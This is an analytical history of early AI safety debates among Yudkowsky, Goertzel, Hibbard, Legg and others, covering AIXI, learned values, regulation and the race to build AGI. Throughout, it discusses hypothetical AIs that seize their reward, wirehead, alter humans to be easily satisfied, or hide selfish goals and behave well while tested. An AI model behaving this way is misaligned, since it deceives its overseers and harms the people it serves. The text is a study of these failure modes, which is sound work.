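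A later proposal, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replaces the rewards with a function that scores what happens in the world under each hypothesis. Such an agent gains nothing by seizing its reward button. But somebody has to write a function that scores how good any whole course of events is, and that is a large part of the problem of Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows how to create some feature of a mind should be able to look at AIXI and see whether the feature is there. He suggested that Goertzel try this with anything he had got working in Webmind or Novamente. Yudkowsky concluded from this test that if Goertzel could not see what made AIXI deadly, he did not know how to make Novamente safe.

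Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. He was typing his emails quickly between more urgent jobs, including a funding meeting and a genetics paper. He was spending about 30% of his time on pure AGI work and hoped to reach 80% in a couple of years. He thought that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was little evidence of what he and his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood "far more deeply".

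This is a good answer to the test as Yudkowsky stated it. A mechanic may miss a fault in an unfamiliar engine and still know their own engine very well. Yudkowsky said that he had not thought hard about AIXI either and had still seen three basic problems as soon as he read the definition, but this mainly shows that he analysed formal definitions quickly.

The test does show, more narrowly, that teaching by reward would be fatal with at least one possible AI. Goertzel's plan relied heavily on teaching Novamente by experience, so he needed to explain how Novamente differed from that AI. Knowing Novamente well would help him do this, but would not be enough on its own.

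Yudkowsky had little sympathy for Goertzel's lack of time. He wrote that tired researchers still face the consequences of their mistakes, and that being too busy to think about a danger was evidence that Goertzel was not ready. He also doubted that winning the argument would change much. He wanted other builders to really fear being wrong, not just politely admit they might be, and he did not know how to make them.

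### Unpublished theory and distant experts

Goertzel credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating that AI morality was a deep and difficult problem. But he did not think any of Yudkowsky's published writings had shown that it had no significant chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky replied, "That is correct." He had based his view that it would not on a large body of unwritten theory, which he said would take a book to explain.

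He did give his conclusion, which was that a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information specifying what we would call moral. People could copy the string from existing humans or recreate the conditions of human evolution in impossible detail, but it would not emerge by itself and was too long to appear by chance. He thought an AI that merely left us alive to regret our mistakes for a billion years would be about as hard to create, because it too would need such a string.

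A random process produces a particular string of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$, which for 100 bits is about one in $10^{30}$. But Goertzel had proposed in 2002 to instil values by a combination of programming and teaching, not to generate goals at random. He could have described this as copying the string from existing humans, a route that Yudkowsky allowed. Yudkowsky's best response would have been to point to the selfish AI, which learns what its teachers want without coming to want it. The claim about the critical string therefore does not settle the matter by itself, because it depends on whether teaching can fail without anyone noticing.

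Yudkowsky then discussed how to judge an expert whose reasoning you can't follow. People evolved in small tribes where almost any sensible conclusion could be explained on the spot, he wrote, so they tend to treat a distant expert as either a witch doctor or a fraud. He advised them instead to check the conclusions they could, use the results to estimate how likely the expert's other conclusions were to be right, and allow for the possibility that the expert was fooling them. He meant his objection to AIXI to be a conclusion that others could check. He had explained the underlying idea to only two other people, but anyone on the list could examine the example.

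This is sensible advice, but an outsider who followed it in 2003 would have got a mixed result. The example showed that Yudkowsky had thought carefully about agents that face copies of themselves. But he had told Legg that the problem was not about Friendliness, so being right about the Prisoner's Dilemma would not show that he was right about how rare safe AIs are. Asking other experts would not have helped much. In the May discussion, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that most game theorists considered cooperation irrational even when it led to a higher payoff. Yudkowsky answered that he disagreed with their consensus, and that his method led to what "any sane non-game-theorist" would do.

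Some of Yudkowsky's criticism of AIXI became easier to assess later. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* summarises an objection that AIXI treats the world as a machine outside itself that sends it experiences. A real version would be a physical object inside that world, and it might drop an anvil on its own hardware because it cannot represent the fact that the hardware does its thinking. Defenders of AIXI replied that humans don't fully understand their own workings either, and that any learner might make a fatal mistake before it learned better. More than twenty years after the exchange, researchers were still trying to prove which of these failures really occur. This suggests that Yudkowsky had noticed a real problem, which counts in his favour as a theorist, but it is not evidence about the critical string.

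Outsiders could accept that silent failure was possible without trusting Yudkowsky, because he had given an example and Goertzel had agreed with it. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was likely. Yudkowsky said he was in the same position on international politics, where he could neither follow the experts nor trust them, and that he ended up not knowing.

Uncertainty was still a reason for some caution, and Yudkowsky was asking for very little at that stage. Novamente was far from human intelligence, so Goertzel could have promised not to build a superhuman AI yet without changing his plans for the year. A reasonable outsider might have let him continue and asked him to say in advance which results would make him stop. The same outsider might also have asked Yudkowsky to write the book. In a 2010 essay, Goertzel was still asking for the full argument.

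### Goertzel's plan of 2004

A year after the exchange, Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) made the case for building first in much more detail. He used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change, fast or slow, that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind. He wrote that nobody knew what would happen to an AI's goals as it repeatedly rewrote itself, and that people could seriously explore this only once they had some fairly intelligent, self-modifying AIs to experiment on.

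His plan began with research on AI below the human level, done as quickly and carefully as possible. He wanted to move quickly because he feared that humans would get advanced nanotechnology or genetic engineering first and use it to destroy themselves. The researchers would then explain their results to the public, so that many people could help decide what to do. If self-modifying AGI looked acceptably safe compared with the other dangers, they would build it quickly and teach it their chosen ethical system. If it looked too frightening, they would build a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, to keep the world much as it was and prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology. Further research would then continue very slowly.

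The plan addresses part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since Goertzel no longer assumed that the experiments would turn out well. He wrote that the Steward might be the best option if nobody could develop a confident, fully worked-out theory of what repeated self-improvement does to an AI quickly enough. So by 2004 he, like Yudkowsky, wanted a theory before anyone let an AI improve itself without limit. They still disagreed about whether people could develop that theory without first experimenting on AGIs.

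The weakest part of the plan is probably the Steward, which would itself be a superhuman AI, built after experiments had suggested that superhuman AI is too dangerous. Goertzel thought it would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI, because its designers would want it to stay the same. But it would still have to watch the whole world and perhaps interfere with the brains of rebellious researchers. If its builders got its goals slightly wrong, they might have no way to correct them.

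Goertzel had a guess about what the experiments would find. He still expected abstract values to outlast concrete ones as an AI rewrote itself, and he now thought that the values that would last best were those matching widespread attractors, which he defined as patterns that a system tends to fall into from many different starting points. He favored happiness, growth and choice, which he together called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He thought that an AI was unlikely to become a megalomaniac unless its designers more or less programmed it with a lust for power.

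That last guess overlooks the main route to disaster in Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't require an AI to lust for power. The AI that takes apart the solar system does so to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Goertzel also saw the stakes differently. He wanted humanity to survive, but said that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice mattered much more than whether the human race continued for millions of years. Someone with those values can reasonably take risks that would horrify a person who cares mainly about human survival.

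The essay partly answers the problem of silent failure. Goertzel proposed to teach a young AI by example and scold it when it behaved badly, but its teachers would also spend a good deal of time studying and modifying its internals. Yudkowsky's programmer judges the selfish AI by its behaviour. If he could look inside it and see that it cooperates only because cooperation serves its interests, he would be warned in time. He would need some theory of what selfishness looks like in the AI's internal structure, but much less than a complete account of morality. Experiments on weak systems might supply that theory.

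### Pei Wang on education and safety

Theory-first advocates still faced similar objections nine years after the exchange. In April 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang debated whether people should accelerate research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities (*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, 2012). Muehlhauser, by then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, favoured doing both. Wang was an AGI researcher at Temple University and the chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*.

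Wang thought people were very unlikely to work out how to make an AGI safe until they had the right idea of what an AGI was and how to build one. He expected safety to come mainly from controlling an AGI's experience, much as education shapes a child, but said even this could not guarantee it. He also said that Friendly AI theory had serious conceptual problems, and that most AGI researchers had ignored it without bothering to criticise it.

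Wang's first point is stronger than a general preference for practical work. A theorist who tried to write safety rules for nuclear reactors in 1850 would not have known about radiation or chain reactions, so most of the rules would have been useless, however careful the theorist was. A theory of safety for the wrong kind of AI could be useless in the same way. But this shows only that people must understand AGI before they can make it safe, not that they must finish building one. An AGI researcher who accepted Wang's argument could still publish a design and delay running it while others looked for flaws.

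Education faces the same difficulty as Goertzel's teaching. It would prevent the failure in Yudkowsky's example only if experience shaped what the AI wanted as well as what it did. Children are born with instincts for affection and fairness that their upbringing can build on, but an AI would have these only if somebody put them there. Wang admitted that education gives no guarantee, which left him without an answer for a case in which a single failure would be irreversible.

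### What experiments on weak systems could test

Experiments could test Goertzel's claim about abstract values. Researchers could give some simple self-modifying programs a general goal and others a specific rule, let them rewrite themselves many times, and count how many of each kept their original goal or rule. If the general goals disappeared as often as the rules, that would be strong evidence against his hypothesis. If the general goals survived, that would be weaker evidence in his favour, since a much more intelligent AI could rewrite itself in ways that the simple programs did not. Goertzel admitted that even such experiments would be "of limited value", because a Transcension would make all earlier expectations obsolete.

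Researchers could also test whether teachers notice a bad goal. One team could deliberately build a weak AI whose only goal is to get reward, and a second team, unaware of this, could train it and try to identify its goal. If the second team often failed, the experiment would safely show that a milder version of silent failure happens in practice. If the second team usually succeeded by inspecting the AI's internals, Goertzel's approach would look more promising. But a weak AI might not be able to deceive anyone deliberately, so teachers who passed this test could still miss deception by a more capable AI.

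The speed of self-improvement is harder to test. Builders can measure how much each round of changes helps with the next, and a steady slow rate would be mildly reassuring. But Yudkowsky expected the rate to rise sharply once an AI became good enough at redesigning itself, and measurements taken before it reached that level could not rule this out.

No experiment on a weak AI can directly test what it would do if it no longer needed people, because it still needs them. Researchers could put it in a simulated world where it has power over simulated humans and see how it treats them. This would catch an AI that did not realise it was in a simulation, but one intelligent enough to be dangerous might realise and behave well until the test was over.

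## Bill Hibbard on learned values and public regulation

In 2001 Bill Hibbard published a proposal for making superintelligent machines safe, and Yudkowsky spent years arguing that it would end in disaster. Nobody could build such a machine to settle the matter, so their dispute is a fairly good test of whether a theorist can refute a design that exists only as a description. The dispute was also political, because Hibbard wanted governments to make developers use his design.

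### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

Hibbard was looking for an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, whose ambiguities he thought nobody could resolve. He wanted to give machines safe motives instead of rules. Yudkowsky later quoted the central passage of the 2001 article, which has three steps:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
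2. Engineers hard-wire the result into a more complex machine as its basic values, so that human happiness rewards it and unhappiness punishes it.
3. The machine learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and those predictions become part of its values.

The third step matters because a machine rewarded only for smiles in the present would never vaccinate a child, while one that predicts happiness over many years would do so even if the child cried.

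This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. Hibbard used the term for that general problem. He named no algorithm for solving it, because he thought nobody yet knew one adequate for intelligence.

Hibbard's proposal had one clear advantage over *Creating Friendly AI*, which was that a machine could start measuring smiles on its first day. In his May 2003 critique, Hibbard pointed out that the book defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, so the programmers would have to choose the values that guided the AI until then. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI.

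Hibbard wrote that a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth and milk, and that as its mind develops, those simple values become connected to a rich understanding of her. He thought the same would happen in any truly intelligent AI, so he did not expect the machine to go on valuing smiles in a crude way.

### Mannequins, smiling faces and tanks

In late May 2003 Yudkowsky described two easy ways for an AI to satisfy Hibbard's measure. It could give everyone a bliss drug or fill space with tiny mannequins that had happy faces and voices. He expected the mannequins to be a silent failure.

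Hibbard replied that he was describing an intelligent mind, which would have a model of the world and connect human happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

But a person can know that diet cola contains no sugar and that sweetness probably evolved as a sign of food, and still enjoy drinking it. Understanding what a reward is for does not always make people want that thing instead. Whether an AI would treat human happiness as Hibbard treated his wife or as people treat sweetness depends on how its learning turns rewards into motives, which Hibbard had not specified.

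Hibbard had a better reply in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). Yudkowsky had by then proposed that an AI should predict what humanity would collectively want and be guided by that. In describing this plan, he mocked systems that tile the universe with smiley faces, but his own system relied on recognising human screams. Hibbard asked how it would recognise emotions reliably if other systems could not. Yudkowsky therefore had the same problem to solve, though this does not fix Hibbard's design.

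The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. In it he quoted the 2001 article and asked whether the resulting AI would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also included a story about the US Army, which he later told at more length in *Magical Categories*. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true, so it can illustrate his point but is not evidence for it.

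Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and a tiny smiley face would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person.

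Yudkowsky objected, as he had with Goertzel, that Hibbard had not specified a design and so could always appeal to a different algorithm. He argued that the tank story illustrated a general weakness of learning from labelled examples. Hibbard had not produced an algorithm without that weakness, and Yudkowsky said he should publish one if he had it. He said he had singled out Hibbard because the editors wanted him to quote named people and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal, whereas other researchers had made similar mistakes only in conversation or hasty emails.

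### Telling two things apart

Six days later Yudkowsky gave a much better answer to the charge of contradiction. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smiling person. But he argued that it also has to classify each as "happiness" or "not happiness", and the pictures do not determine which classification is right.

An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take $2^4 = 16$ forms. Any way of sorting those 16 images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept of a smile, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ concepts. If a teacher labels six of the images, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ concepts still fit the labels. Each unlabeled image is a smile under 512 of these concepts and a non-smile under the other 512.

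For black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, as in Yudkowsky's essay, there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible concepts. Any realistic number of labels still leaves a vast number of these concepts possible. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others, determines how it classifies the unlabelled images.

This argument applies to every learner, including children, who do learn what a smile is, so it does not show that an AI would choose a bad concept. Yudkowsky also needed a reason to expect a small mismatch to matter, and there is a good one. Suppose a recogniser agrees with people about all but one in a million kinds of object. An AI that only meets objects by chance will rarely come across the exception, but one that can build anything and is looking for the easiest way to get reward may well find it and then make nothing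 else. Hibbard's defence was that the recogniser would be very accurate, but accuracy on ordinary faces is weak evidence of accuracy on objects that nobody has made yet.

There is also no contradiction if the AI has two parts. In the 2001 design, simpler machines produce the recogniser, which engineers then fix in place. The rest of the AI can later learn exactly what people mean by happiness while the recogniser keeps rewarding it for something else.

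So a theorist did not have to build anything to refute the claim that the 2001 description was enough to make an AI safe. One example of a system that fits the description and fails would be sufficient. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky for a much stronger argument, one showing that reinforcement learning *must* lead to a failure of either intelligence or friendliness. Yudkowsky did not show this, and did not need to in order to refute the 2001 claim. But his examples could not support his 2003 statement that Hibbard's architecture was "invariably fatal".

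Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). He suggested giving the AI code to compare its plans with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and thought it a good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check its plans before acting would rewire anyone before checking.

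Whether the AI would rewire its programmers to win their approval depends on its design. If it must ask before carrying out any plan, it cannot rewire them without asking, but if it tries to maximize approval, rewiring them is an efficient way to do so. Loosemore thought the disaster stories assumed a rigid, logic-based AI, and he preferred designs in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision. He noted that no logic-based system had reached human-level general intelligence, while some seven billion humans worked roughly the way he preferred. This is a reasonable objection to predictions about all AIs, but it does not help Hibbard much, since his machine did try to maximize one thing.

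### The 2004 design and its six conditions

By 2006 Hibbard had dropped the fixed recogniser. He quoted to Yudkowsky a 2004 paper that proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep relearning who counts as human and when humans are happy, with agreement from the humans it currently recognised as its reward. The second would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward.

Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI could make tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces. Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. But the AI has to recognise people correctly before it can be rewarded for agreeing with them. If it ever begins to count the speakers as people, it will treat their chirps as human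 agreement, which will reinforce the mistake.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack the strongest version of his idea and listed six conditions for it. The AI would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human does, and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people, and give unhappiness extra weight. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another.

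These conditions prevent some disasters. Suppose ten people have happiness 6 and two have happiness −8, on a scale from −10 to 10. Without the extra weight on unhappiness, the average is about 3.7. An AI that averaged only over the living could raise this to 6 by killing the two unhappy people. If the dead count as −10, killing them lowers the average to about 3.3, so the AI has a reason to keep them alive.

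However, the AI could also alter all twelve people so that each scores 10. Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions without making this argument. He called them rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and said they had nothing to do with his criticism. Another SL4 member, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that it would aim for long-term life satisfaction, and that nobody would recognise a person in that state as satisfied with life. He asked why the AI would do something to people that they clearly would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, while the AI cared only about what made them happy.

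### The error that Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually gave up the idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI in the versions he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008 would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. Powell had told him something similar six years earlier, though Hibbard credited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey for the general problem. He still rejected the smiling-faces objection, which he now called moot.

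Hibbard changed his mind because of theoretical arguments about a machine that did not exist. Nobody had run an experiment in the meantime, so the change is good evidence that such arguments can persuade a researcher. It also counts a little against Yudkowsky, who was right that the design was dangerous but chose an example that did not persuade Hibbard.

By then Hibbard was working on a different kind of design. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an AI should judge outcomes by its learned model of the world instead of by what it observes. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) developed the idea. In simplified form, the AI scores a history $h$ of its actions and observations as

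$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u(h, z),$$

where $q$ is the model it has learned and each $z$ is one way the hidden states of the world might have unfolded according to that model. Take an AI that gets a score of 1 if a room is warm and 0 if it is cold. It could tape a photo of a thermometer reading 21 degrees over its camera. An AI that scored its observations would give itself 1. An AI that scored its model would remember taping up the photo, perhaps conclude that the room had a 5% chance of being warm, and score 0.05. It would gain nothing from the trick.

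A later mathematical analysis, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), largely supports Hibbard on this point. In its framework, an ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the highest possible utility by deluding itself so that its reward always reads 1. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to do this. Hibbard said that his functions differed in spirit from the paper's, so the result may not cover his exact proposal. The paper also distinguishes this problem from another, in which an agent that is still learning its goals steers the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. The second problem seems more serious for a design like Hibbard's from 2004, which keeps relearning what happiness is.

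Scoring the model does not by itself prevent the error of 2012 either. If the AI tapes a photo over its camera, its model will still show that the room is cold, but if it alters people until they are easy to satisfy, the model will correctly show that they are satisfied. Hibbard said that another of his 2012 papers, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", had superseded the old idea. He records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his dated list of writings, that this paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at that year's conference. The same month, he became a research associate of the Institute, which he had been criticising for nine years.

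### A draft law for AI

Hibbard thought the technical problem mattered less than the political one. In his 2003 critique, he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not researchers' $5,000 desktops. The owners would choose their AIs' values, so a company's AI would seek profit and a government's would seek military and political power. He believed only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force the owners to make AI serve everybody.

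*Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. It relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the danger was accident, not bad motives. He argued that someone who wanted an AI to make him rich would probably fail to give it that goal, and would die along with everyone else. He also thought Hibbard was assuming that inspectors could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. Yudkowsky said he could not yet write guidelines that would protect a researcher who did not understand the subject well enough to have written them.

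Hibbard replied that people already expected government workers to judge whether nuclear plants were safe. He also wanted the teachers of young AIs to go through the kind of screening used for people who control major weapons.

Hibbard saw three options for governments: prohibit AI, leave it unregulated, or regulate it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested prohibition, but Hibbard thought people would want the benefits of AI and outlaws would build it anyway. He took the Institute and most of SL4 to favor no regulation, and he put the chance of unsafe AI in that case close to 1. He therefore favored regulation, but not immediately, because he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and rules would hold back early research. He expected years or decades more to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. Someone who expected a hard takeoff would have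 much less reason to think governments could react in time.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely, and said that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Three days later Hibbard drafted one. It required any learning machine capable of at least $N$ operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that $N$ should be about $10^{15}$, and allowed exemptions for mundane uses.

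The strict version would ban all such machines outside a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A milder version would also license private projects, but inspectors would work inside the design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied. To catch cheats, the government would restrict chips faster than $N/M$, where $M$ is 1,000 or 10,000, or make them stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. It would also cultivate informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

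With $M$ at 1,000, the limit per chip is $10^{12}$ operations per second, so a cheater would need at least a thousand legal chips to reach $N$. Hibbard admitted that the scheme would be in trouble if someone achieved human-level intelligence with $10^{11}$ operations per second. Anyone could then run it on a tenth of one legal chip's capacity.

Yudkowsky raised his mannequin objection in reply to this draft. If he was right about the design, the law would have required every large project to build an AI that kills people. Hibbard's later change of mind strengthens this objection. If Congress had passed his rule in 2003, the law would have required the hard-wired recogniser he had dropped by 2006 and an approach he declared mistaken in 2012.

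But the objection applies only to the rule about values. A government could license large machines, inspect them and limit their hardware without telling anyone which values to install. Yudkowsky believed that most people who tried to build an AGI would destroy the world by accident. On that view, limiting who may run large machines looks useful even if the officials enforcing the limit cannot recognise a safe design.

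### The charge of contempt for democracy

In his message about the draft, Yudkowsky also wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

In a note added to his critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, which he said came from contempt for the general public. This attitude reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while looking down on ordinary people. He cited Yudkowsky's message and one from another list member, Samantha Atkins, who had written that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra.

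Atkins's message fits the charge well, but she was giving her own opinion on a mailing list, so it is weak evidence about the Institute. Yudkowsky complained that Congress lacked a particular kind of knowledge, and he said much the same about nearly everyone trying to build an AGI. He also wanted the AI's morality to represent the whole species, not any one person or civilisation. Still, under his approach the public would have had no say in who built the AI and no way to check that the builders understood what they were doing. Hibbard could reasonably object to that even if nobody at the Institute felt contempt.

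Hibbard also doubted that the government would let the Institute finish its work. In his 2005 critique, he recalled George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose work the US government suppressed when he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard expected the government to do the same to any small group that came close to true AI.

Hibbard continued the political campaign after abandoning the technical design. In 2016 he helped launch a petition for transparency in AI and wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones. Some critics of the petition replied that open-source AI would show careless people how to build dangerous AI.

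## Shane Legg's race argument against theory first

Hibbard wanted governments to stop careless AI projects, but Shane Legg assumed that nobody would. He argued that a team that insisted on finishing its theory of safety first would arrive too late to matter. Legg made this case in four comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's essay about giving up his plans to write code, in the autumn of 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He still took the danger seriously, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease.

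### Why the theorists would come second

Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as working out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because people who try to solve safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that solved safety first probably wouldn't win the race.

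Legg returned to the first reason when Alexander Kruel questioned him for LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, which began in 2011. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because it was hard to say how to make a human-level AI safe when researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in the meantime, but he did not trust an abstract analysis of the whole problem.

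He also knew from his own work how little mathematics might deliver. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 essay, quotes a result from his thesis about programs that predict sequences. Very powerful predictors exist, but they are necessarily complex, and mathematical analysis cannot discover them because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The essay suggests that something similar might rule out a provably Friendly AI, and adds that Legg once thought he had sketched a proof of this, but it did not hold up. A commenter objected that even if nobody can prove that a design is powerful, somebody might still prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe. So the thesis result makes it harder to find an AGI by pure mathematics, but leaves open whether people can prove one safe after finding it.

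Legg supported his second reason with a forecast. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop ($10^{15}$ operations per second), researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a kind of layered neural network), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. He was right about the theory and too early about superintelligence, but that error doesn't help the theorists, because his argument requires only that superintelligence arrive before the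 theory.

Legg's alternative was to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since he expected it to decide the outcome. He thought it might not be hard to improve on what would happen otherwise. Most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of these researchers was going to switch on such a machine, Legg would rather it probably killed everyone than almost certainly did.

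In 2009 he proposed an organisation to do this, modelled on a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising AGI teams and replace those that made no progress. A separate effort would develop general ideas about safety until one team began to make serious progress, and everyone would then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. This would improve the odds of funding the team that reaches AGI first, but it would leave the hardest safety work until near the end. The plan would work only if months or years passed between an AGI becoming clearly promising and becoming dangerous.

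### The replies of Yudkowsky and Nesov

Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI problems are themselves AGI problems, with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable. He wrote that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself, rather than a module that engineers add to it. On this view, Legg was wrong to think that theorists working on Friendly AI were sitting out the race to build AGI.

Legg replied that this didn't change his point. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. This seems right unless the restrictions also help the group find a solution. According to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, some people at the Singularity Institute thought they would, because work on Friendliness forces a team to make basic design decisions correctly and so saves it a great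 deal of effort later. Fox and Sotala doubted this. They thought a team willing to use any imperfect technique that worked would have a decisive lead.

Yudkowsky's other reply repeated the essay's point that doing better than rivals is not enough, so a team that lacks the time to make its AGI safe fails. He asked Legg, "Who are you trying to negotiate with?" He also thought researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had left.

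An AGI can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. But Legg was comparing the chances of two strategies, not arguing for a lower standard of safety. He answered that commitment to Friendly AI theory would also make no difference if somebody else launched first. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may do well to ignore rivals, but judging whether the proof will be ready in time requires considering them.

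Vladimir Nesov made the argument more carefully. He wrote that there was no point in arriving sooner unless you knew your plan led somewhere good, and that beating other projects mattered only if you could offer a better outcome than they could. Legg thought a partly safe AGI was a better outcome. Nesov replied with the example of guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who knows the first 100 bits has one chance in $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, of guessing the rest. Finding another 10 bits at the last minute makes a correct guess about a thousand times more likely, but the chance is still less than one in a trillion.

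The example assumes that safety is all or nothing. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought common sense suggested a range of outcomes, some much better than others, and warned that treating the problem as pass-or-fail could do serious harm if it was not really like that. What counts as a pass also matters. Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*, said a safe AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He agreed that people should aim for more, but this standard is much weaker than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong.

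By the end of the exchange, Legg and Nesov disagreed less than they seemed to. Legg asked for a concrete case in which someone would not want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, and Nesov did not give one. Nesov said he had no objection if "working on safety" meant halting the deployment of an AGI and developing a Friendly one from its design. He also accepted that thinking about how to build AGI might yield a crucial insight, as long as it remained a way of studying Friendliness, and called this dangerous but possibly useful. But he rejected improving a design as far as time allowed and then running it.

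### The race calculation

A simple model shows what Legg and his critics disagreed about. Let $q$ be the chance that the safety-minded team builds the first powerful AGI, $s$ the chance that its AGI is safe, and $r$ the chance that a rival's is safe. If the first AGI settles the outcome, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = qs + (1-q)r.$$

The numbers below are illustrative, and neither side proposed them.

| Strategy | $q$ | $s$ | $r$ | Chance of a safe outcome |
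|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory first, slow | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0545 |
| Build quickly, some safety | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Build quickly, almost no safety | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |

The slow team is nine times as likely to build a safe AGI if it wins, but only a tenth as likely to win, so the first two strategies are almost equally likely to produce a safe AGI. If the hurried team's chance of safety is 0.001, its overall chance of producing a safe AGI falls by a factor of ten.

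The same formula can be written as

$$P(\text{safe}) = r + q(s-r),$$

so a team improves on what its rivals would have done only by the amount $q(s-r)$. In the last row this is negative, because the hurried team is even less safe than its rivals. That is an odd result for people who at least thought about safety. Nesov's view fits better if everybody without a real theory is equally hopeless. With $s$ and $r$ both at 0.001, the fast team gets 0.001 and the slow team about 0.046.

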